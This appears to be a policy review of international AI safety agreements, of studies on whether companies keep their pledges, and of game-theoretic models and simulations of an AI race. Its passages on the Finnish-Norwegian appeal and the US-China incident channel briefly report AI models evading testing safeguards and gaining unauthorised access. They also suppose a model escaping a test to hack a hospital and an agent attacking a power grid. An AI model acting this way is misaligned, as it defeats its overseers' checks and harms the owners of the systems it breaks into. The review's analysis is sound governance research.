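Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. To enforce it elsewhere, the two countries would first deny outsiders advanced chips and the equipment to make them, then use sanctions, and if necessary disrupt a project directly. Direct disruption could start the kind of conflict an agreement is supposed to prevent, particularly if the target had nuclear weapons.

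Trade pressure is less dangerous and would probably work on most countries, which need foreign chips and foreign customers. It would work much less well on the United States, because certified states that banned products containing American AI would cut themselves off from much of the world's best technology and might drop the ban before the United States joined. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes trade as a powerful incentive if the leading AI states adopt the agreement themselves. None of these designs has a convincing way to make the United States or China join.

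## What governments and companies have agreed so far

Governments and AI companies have signed many texts on AI since 2023. Among the main ones, only a Council of Europe convention sets binding rules on how states treat AI. The others are appeals, company pledges, supply-chain pacts and understandings between leaders. More signatories often join after a text is launched, so each count in the table has a date.

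| Agreement | Signatories (date of count) | Force | What it asks of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies (May 2024) | Voluntary | Set risk thresholds and stop if they cannot stay below them |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 16 states and the EU (September 2025) | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Nothing, unless a state chooses to cover private firms |
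| Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative | 24 signatories (June 2026) | Non-binding | Nothing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, led by China | 29 states (July 2026) | Agreement to found an organisation | No known duties |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, led by Finland and Norway | 22 leaders (21 September 2026) | Appeal | Testing before release and independent evaluation |
| US-China incident channel and dialogue | Two governments (26 September 2026) | Political understanding | Nothing |
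| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Nine states and nine companies (10 November 2026) | Non-binding | Disclose risks and be able to shut models down |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration was easier to sign because it committed them to little more than further research and talks.

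At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies committed to more than states did. Sixteen developers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper this is a conditional halt, much like the one in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. But each company sets its own thresholds, as under the EU's Code of Practice, and no public examiner decides whether it has crossed them.

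Later summits gave more attention to investment and access. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, although China signed it. At the New Delhi summit a year later, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration, but its terms were very general.

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process shows how easily a voluntary scheme can lose political attention. Through it, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, invites companies to report how they manage risk. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the texts from the G7 leaders' meeting in Évian, France, that June did not mention the process, according to Tanner and colleagues. The leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce, and adopted nine declarations, one of which called for AI systems suited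 to children's ages.

### The Council of Europe convention

The convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to apply their existing commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI. GPPi groups the duties under three headings. States must make sure AI activities follow principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination. They must give people whose rights an AI system significantly affects access to information about it and a way to challenge its decisions. They must also keep assessing the risks, and may ban or suspend some uses.

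The convention's duties automatically cover only public authorities and private firms acting on their behalf. Each state decides whether and how to apply them to other companies, and must declare its choice when it ratifies. The convention would therefore cover a city council that used an algorithm to detect benefit fraud, but might not cover a company training a frontier model for sale to the public.

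American negotiators insisted on this arrangement because they had no authority from Congress to regulate private AI more widely. Canada, Japan and Britain backed them. The European Commission wanted the opposite default, with companies covered unless a state exempted them. It conceded the point to win more signatures, which it could do at little risk because European companies would have to obey the AI Act anyway.

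The United States and the EU swapped positions on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly because China could then not join without accepting limits on its security services. EU member states would not give the Commission a mandate to negotiate on the subject, so Article 3 excludes it. States are still expected to respect international law in their national security work.

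The two compromises removed most of what matters to an AI race, which takes place mainly in private laboratories and defence ministries. Civil-society groups objected to both, arguing that most risks to rights come from how private companies design and use AI, and that states could use the security exemption to cover abuses. The negotiators answered that a strict treaty with few members would do less good than a flexible one with many. That argument is reasonable for a convention on human rights, whose members can tighten their own rules without waiting for others, but it is much weaker where safety depends on what the largest developers do.

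The compromise has only partly succeeded. By September 2025, 16 states and the EU had signed, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay, but China took no part. Signatories must still ratify the treaty to become full parties, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. The Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU ratify, but GPPi's timeline, which runs to the end of that year, lists no completed ratification. The Europeans weakened the text partly to accommodate the United States, which may never ratify it. The United States signed under President Biden, but his successor has since cancelled the executive order on AI that its negotiators had used as a guide.

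### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The United Nations has the widest membership of any forum but has asked the least of its members. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in July 2026. One of the report's main arguments is that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The panel also documented links between chatbots' tendency to flatter users and severe harm to mental health. It traced the gap between rich and poor countries to both unequal access to AI and unequal power over how it develops.

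Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A six-month consultation had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues describe the large powers' positions as quite different. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth.

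Some participants in a later expert discussion thought the meeting was the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract, with no clear way forward. The panel has three years to work, but the General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Unless the Assembly extends that mandate, the panel will still be reporting after the dialogue meant to discuss its findings has ended.

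The panel could still be useful for a stricter agreement. If American and Chinese officials ever negotiate a limit, they will need a description of the risks written by neither side. The panel could provide one, since its members come from every UN region. One of its planned briefs will examine how well different AI governance instruments work.

### Two groupings led by rivals

China and the United States have each been gathering partners. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and President Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meetings. The organisation is provisionally based in Shanghai and has no known limits on frontier models. Chinese officials present it as a place for countries to cooperate on innovation, which addresses poorer states' complaint that safety talks neglect access.

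The US State Department coordinates Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. It began with a non-binding declaration in December 2025. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, joined at a Washington summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

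Pax Silica may have an unintended use in arms control. The State Department is offering $1 million to $50 million per project for a platform that would record where chips come from and speed their passage through customs, starting with Panama's ports. A treaty that limited training compute would also require tracking where chips go. But the platform is meant to move goods faster between partners, and it would reveal little about chips that China makes for itself.

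Neither grouping asks developers to slow down. Both could make racing worse if members came to see AI as a contest that one camp wins, and Villalobos and Maas warned of such a split in 2024. The American camp, at least, is not closed so far. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined Pax Silica in June, and three months later their leaders all signed an appeal for tighter control of frontier models.

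### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

That appeal came from Finland and Norway. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done that summer. By 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, France, Britain and Japan had not signed, though the appeal was still open to others.

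The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region obtain trusted evaluations. Their boldest request is that UN member states "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

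The text came closer to the institutions that researchers propose than any earlier text backed by as many heads of government, but it is only a request to explore such an institution. The institution would have the power to convene states when a model crossed a threshold, but not to halt the model's training, and the leaders did not name any thresholds. A meeting could still be useful because it would force governments to respond to a specific model at a specific moment.

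The signatories also asked for more than most of them could deliver, because most of the computing power for AI is in the United States and China. Germany or Singapore can require tests on models sold to its own citizens, but it cannot send an evaluator into a laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron brought companies and governments together in one text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which builds on the Seoul commitments and the Finnish-Norwegian appeal. It resulted from a meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, took part, most of them by video.

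The full text, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has three main commitments:

- **Evaluation.** The signatories will set up a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse and loss of control. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and build a public repository, which could hold test results and benchmarking tools.
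- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose what their models can do, where they fail and what risks they carry. They will also put in place ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use.
- **Warning.** The signatories will share information on serious incidents and set up rapid alerts. Policymakers will offer confidential channels to whistleblowers.

The shutdown promise includes training and internal use, which the AI Act may not cover. But the signatories made it only for operations "within their control", which leaves out copies that other people run from published model parameters. Some signatories, such as Mistral AI, publish these parameters.

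Other promises are worded more softly. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, which would let a company that already uses outside testers carry on as before. Policymakers recognise the need for clear laws on liability for large-scale damage but do not promise to pass any.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI-safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. The text contains no shared limits on risk. The companies have promised to be able to switch a model off but have not agreed on when they would have to, so each would decide for itself, as under the Code of Practice.

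Agreeing on a standard format before setting hard limits has some merit. Governments need comparable test results before they can set a common limit, and a standard format would help provide them. Fewer companies would probably also have signed a declaration with hard limits. The risk is that signatories will treat the preparatory work as sufficient, as governments sometimes do with framework conventions.

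Counts of the first signatories differ. Stanciuc, writing on the evening of 10 November, listed six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies. The Dutch government's list from the same day has nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States, China, Germany, Google or Meta. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion but did not sign for the United States.

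Google and Meta both signed the Seoul commitments, and Google DeepMind agreed in May 2026 to let the US government evaluate its models before deployment. But as long as Google stays out of the Paris promises, a competitor that takes them seriously will carry burdens that one of its strongest rivals does not. Britain signed the Paris text and three weeks later proposed another one, the Manchester Compact.

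### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have dealt with each other mainly outside these forums. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each side alert the other to AI incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the discussions left out export controls on chips, which probably made the talks easier.

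Expectations were low when Xi arrived in Washington a few days later. On AI safeguards, Trump said he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs.

The United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both in a one-page statement. It added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree*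 (2026) reports.

Despite its misleading name, the dialogue is about AI in general. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, and the White House says both countries have agreed to use his term. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would prevent. The announcement doesn't commit either side to refrain from building one.

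The fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose a Chinese company's model escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's computers. China might report it at once, or might decide that a company's accident did not concern another government. The United States would face the same choice over an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. At the Manhattan talks, the United States had suggested covering incidents that threaten national security, but each government decides for itself which incidents do.

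Even a vague channel could be valuable in a crisis. If an AI agent attacked a power grid without orders, the victim might mistake the attack for an act of war, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Such a channel would make a race less dangerous without slowing it. The American government seems to want no more than that. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to The Next Web's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

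Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would also let the two sides share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better testing helps both countries without taking away either one's lead, so sharing these methods may be the part of the dialogue most likely to produce results. It could also help with a later treaty, since each side would know how the other measures danger.

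After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that they both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) reported his statement that the two had agreed to work out joint safety measures. Both reports rest on Trump's own account, and the measures themselves were still to be worked out. Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

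The understanding on military AI that Bessent described afterwards has more content, but its scope is uncertain. In the interview quoted by AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing its own target, while the second might cover only the decision to launch a campaign. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Even Bessent's narrower wording goes further than that if it includes conventional war. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

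### Whether companies keep their promises

Researchers have so far checked whether companies keep their pledges mostly by reading what the companies publish. The best-known pledges are eight commitments that the White House obtained from seven developers in July 2023 and from nine more companies over the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' parameters from theft and report publicly on what their systems can do.

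Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into a detailed scoring guide and gave companies credit for each practice they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average across the 16 companies was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model parameters, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

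A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it. Companies have good reason not to disclose how they guard their models' parameters, because the details would help a thief. The scores may also favor companies with large communications teams. But the pledges are meant partly to reassure rivals, who have little reason to trust a promise that outsiders cannot check. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet each commitment.

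The study cannot show whether the pledge changed what the companies did. To find out, researchers would have to compare them with similar companies that had promised nothing, or with their own conduct before 2023. Many of these companies already tested their models and published some results, so part of each score may reflect habits they would have kept anyway.

The Seoul commitments have led to more published documents and at least one public dispute. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full details of its safety testing. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The commitments call for public transparency but set no deadline for each model, so neither side could prove its case. The Code of Practice avoids this problem by requiring a report to the AI Office when a model is released.

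*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

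These marks are harsh partly because they hold companies to the standard of risk management expected of an airline or a nuclear plant, which the Seoul signatories did not promise to meet. The marks grade written frameworks, so they may not reflect how careful a company is in practice. SaferAI also campaigns for stricter rules. But it found that the companies generally did not specify the level of capability at which they would pause development, which bears directly on their Seoul promise to stop. If a company has never said where it would stop, no one can show that it broke this promise.

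## Models and simulations of an AI race

Game theorists study when states would keep a promise to hold back on AI even if it means giving something up. They represent each state's choices with a few numbers called payoffs, which measure how good each outcome is for that state.

### Two states that can race or hold back

Suppose two states can each race or hold back. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 because it gains a lead, and the other gets 0.

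Each state then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at RAND, an American research institute, developed in 1950. A treaty without enforcement would not change the outcome, because each state would still gain by breaking it.

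Now suppose that racing also endangers everyone. If at least one state races, each loses an extra 2 on average, which is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do.

| What the states do | Payoffs without the shared loss | Payoffs with a shared loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for its rival | 2 for the racer, −2 for its rival |
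| Both race | 1 each | −1 each |

A lone racer now gets only 2, so neither state wants to abandon mutual restraint. But mutual racing is also stable, because a state that stopped alone would drop from −1 to −2. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. With these payoffs, each state wants to hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is above 50%. If the shared loss were 4, that threshold would fall to 25%.

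### Why beliefs about danger matter

Restraint becomes stable in this example only when the expected loss exceeds 1, the amount a state gains by racing alone. If each state would lose 20 in a catastrophe, the threshold is a 5% probability of catastrophe, and governments have to act on their estimate of that probability.

The two governments also have to hold similar beliefs about the expected loss. Suppose one puts it at 2 and the other at 0.5. The less worried government expects 3.5 from racing alone, which is more than the 3 it would get if both held back, so it races. The more worried government expects this and races too, because racing gives it −1 and holding back alone gives it −2. One sceptical government is enough to keep both racing, so evidence that both accept, perhaps from the UN panel, could help to restrain a race.

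Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a general version of the tipping point. They model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Racing dominates when:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Here A is the value of getting AGI first, B is the value of coming second, c is the shared cost of rushing, and x is the chance that a cautious state beats a rushing rival. If A is 20, B is 4 and x is 0.25, the left side is 0.25 × 16 = 4, so restraint can be stable only if the shared cost is above 4. Raising B would also help, and a treaty could do that by guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits.

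A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, expresses the same idea in probabilities. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory is good, a mutual pause is stable once the probability of catastrophe passes 10%. If a catastrophe would be only as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50%. One reader objected that leaders may value victory more than this suggests, for instance if they expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old age.

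Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add the size of the leader's advantage. They assume that a state which wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and they measure that harm against the value of a safe win. Take two evenly matched states that would each gain nothing by coming second. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they examine, their formulas give these results:

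- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states may settle on either a mutual pause or a mutual race.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other does not.

If losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, and the leading state would win 88% of the time in an even contest, the leader pauses but the state behind keeps racing because it has little hope of winning otherwise. Greater uncertainty about the technology makes a pause easier to sustain, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins.

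These results depend on optimistic assumptions about pausing. In the formulas, a state that pauses can still win later, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. The model therefore gives stronger support to a temporary halt to improve safety than to a permanent ban. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

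Restraint looks hopeless in other models. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Danger is not included, so cutting safety to gain speed always increases the payoff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes danger but concludes that it fails to deter. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. But a state that waits in an AI race still suffers the catastrophe if its rival loses control of its AI.

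That argument explains why mutual racing is hard to leave, but it assumes the rival will keep racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) instead see the race as a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing towards it risks war and loss of control, so states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate. The two views differ mainly on whether each state can expect the other to stop.

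### How inspection could hold an agreement together

Inspection can make restraint stable even if governments see no shared danger. Take the payoffs without the shared loss again. Suppose inspectors detect cheating with probability d, and detection costs the cheater F. Cheating is then worth 4 − d × F on average, against 3 for restraint, so the agreement holds when:

d × F > 1

If inspectors catch one cheater in four (d = 0.25), the penalty has to exceed 4, so a cheater must stand to lose more than the whole payoff from racing alone. If they catch half, a penalty above 2 is enough. How often inspectors could catch cheaters in practice is a technical question.

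It is hard to see who would impose such a penalty on the United States or China. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that nobody does, and that the other country resumes racing when it discovers a breach. Each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from cheating undetected and 1.0 from an open race. Cheating undetected therefore pays 0.7 more than the pause, but being caught lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2, so a detection rate of 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%, is enough to deter it. At that rate, a country that cheated anyway would still go undetected about two times in three. A government that could not survive one successful breach by the other country would want a much higher detection rate.

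Inspectors also have to find the breach in time. In Gan's example, the weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to overtake a paused leader. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that began two years later would need less than six months. Evenly matched rivals would have less time to react than the countries in this example. Faster detection costs more, and after month 18.9 the countries would no longer pay for it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

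Gan chose the payoffs and took much of the rest from a fictional scenario, so the dates are not forecasts. The mechanism is more useful than the dates. A pause that froze AI capabilities but let both sides keep buying chips would become more fragile every month, which supports the proposal by Scher and colleagues to limit chips as well.

States that deal with each other repeatedly can also threaten to race later if the other cheats now. Abraham and colleagues point out that this works only if nobody knows which round will be the last. If both sides know, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first. AGI could end the game at any time, so the threat deters less as AGI gets closer. In their model, restraint is easier while AGI still looks distant and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime.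 This suggests states should negotiate early.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would sacrifice to win. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

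A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity, e, if a rival wins safely. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Each of the n teams then cuts safety until the extra chance of winning no longer justifies the extra chance of disaster. This gives a safety level of:

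s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A higher μ means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. For μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
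| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the modeled race is more dangerous when all teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's safety level then depends on the size of its lead. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and therefore a 70% chance of disaster. Teams have less reason to take risks when they do not know how close the race is.

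There are exceptions. If capability matters a great deal (high μ) and each team knows only its own, adding teams can lower the risk slightly, because the winner is then more likely to be a capable team that saw no need to skimp on safety. When μ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

The dangerous information in the model is about capability. Inspectors could confirm that a country is keeping to a limit without revealing how far ahead it is, so agreements that rely on openness could avoid this danger. The model does not allow for agreements, since each team chooses its safety level alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust, which supports the idea of a joint laboratory, though the model leaves out the risk of concentrating power in one.

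### How safety work can feed a race

Making AI safer can make racing more attractive. In the two-state example, suppose that researchers reduce the shared loss from 2 to 0.5. A lone racer now gets 3.5, more than the 3 from mutual restraint, so both states race and end up with 0.5 each, worse off than when fear of the larger loss held them back. In this model, safety research does harm only if the states had been holding back. If they had already been racing, the same research would have raised their payoffs from −1 to 0.5.

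Gan finds a similar effect. If racing at full speed has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1 at the original monitoring cost. More danger does not always help, though. If the chance is 75%, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first rather stay paused than race. Its threat to resume racing is not credible until safety research during the pause has made racing survivable, which takes about six months. The agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

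A treaty could use safety research to reward compliance. If both countries match each other's safety work only while they keep the agreement, cooperating becomes safer without making cheating safer. In Gan's main example, the agreement then lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. This may be hard to arrange in practice, since a country that leaves the agreement keeps what it has learned.

Safety rules in one country can backfire too. Gan models a rule that slows the leading country whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The leader's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%, but the chance of one somewhere in the world rises from 80% to 97%. The rule slows the leader late in the race, when its systems are already dangerous, and gives an unregulated rival time to build equally dangerous ones. A rule that reserves 25% of the leader's computing power for safety and 5%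 for capability research throughout the race cuts the worldwide risk to 41%. Whether one country's rules help or harm therefore depends on when they slow its developers and how the developers use the time.

### When regulation helps and when it harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to model a population of development teams rather than two calculating states. In each round, a team either follows safety precautions or ignores them to move faster. Teams imitate successful ones, so the model shows which behaviour spreads.

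*Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a later overview, finds that regulation is unnecessary in two situations. In the first, precautions are best for society and careful teams prosper without regulation. In the second, the danger is so low that society does better if teams skip precautions, which they do. Regulation is needed between these two situations, where society would benefit from precautions but reckless teams do better than careful ones.

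If regulators punish every team that skips precautions, they make the intermediate cases safer but suppress useful innovation where the danger is low. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing only teams that promised to be safe and then broke their promise greatly reduces unsafe behaviour in the model without over-regulating. This would work in practice only if the most dangerous developers had some reason to make the promise.

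The models' results also depend on who suffers when something goes wrong. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) assumes that the risk falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone. That is reasonable for a faulty medical product, whose maker loses customers, but much less so for losing control of an AI system. If reckless teams could pass most of the harm on to others, more cases would probably need regulation.

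### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Deterrence could restrain a rival that refuses to sign any agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks could range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing data centres.

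*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It adds that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and had the means to disrupt it, and critics doubt that either condition would be met.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay that gives its author's own views, argues that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers can go back to a saved copy of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. The difference between delaying and stopping a project affects deterrence in the two-state example without the shared loss. If sabotage cut a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 1, the threat would deter racing whenever sabotage had more than a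 one-in-three chance of success. If sabotage only delayed the racer, leaving a payoff of 3.5, racing would beat restraint even if every attack succeeded.

Seeing what a rival is building may be just as hard. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line, and expects it would take months and that rivals could detect it. The MIRI essay replies that AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment to act. States might threaten sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that the MAIM proposal underestimates how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

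Critics also question whether the threatened attacks are feasible. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum call deterrence promising but warn that it may not last, because developers could learn to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, leaving only missile strikes.

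Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into a stable standoff. That is a plausible prediction about how states behave, but it doesn't answer the objection that attacks may only delay a project. A state that found this out would have to choose between giving up and escalating. The MIRI essay proposes a much earlier red line, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. But states would then lose some of the benefits of advanced AI.

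### What happened when people played the race

Simulation games use human players instead of formulas. In Intelligence Rising, four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Most sessions have 8 to 12 players. Each turn covers about two years, and each team picks up to two policy actions and decides what AI research to do, openly or in secret. A facilitator then announces the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes observations from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

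Companies usually raced each other while assuring governments that they cared about safety. In almost every game, the facilitator asked a team about to release the most advanced kind of AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, but no team ever did. Teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one major team broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

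In the games that went well, states usually cooperated early. Prospects were best when states spent years building trust and then signed treaties with strict verification. Some groups paused before reaching the most advanced AI, which often prevented a catastrophe. Agreements rushed through at the end tended to collapse.

The facilitators also came to think that a good outcome often requires the leading state to guarantee its rivals' independence. Otherwise a rival may see the leader's AI as a threat to its survival and attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this problem mathematically. A leading state tries to show that it would not use a decisive advantage against its rival, and the rival decides whether to believe it or start a preventive war. None of the treaty designs described earlier fully addresses this fear, although a joint laboratory would reduce it.

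These games are weak evidence about how often real agreements would fail. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players worked in AI or were training to, and some came from a community that already worried about AI risk. The rules made technical progress fast, and a dice roll usually decided whether the final AI was safe.

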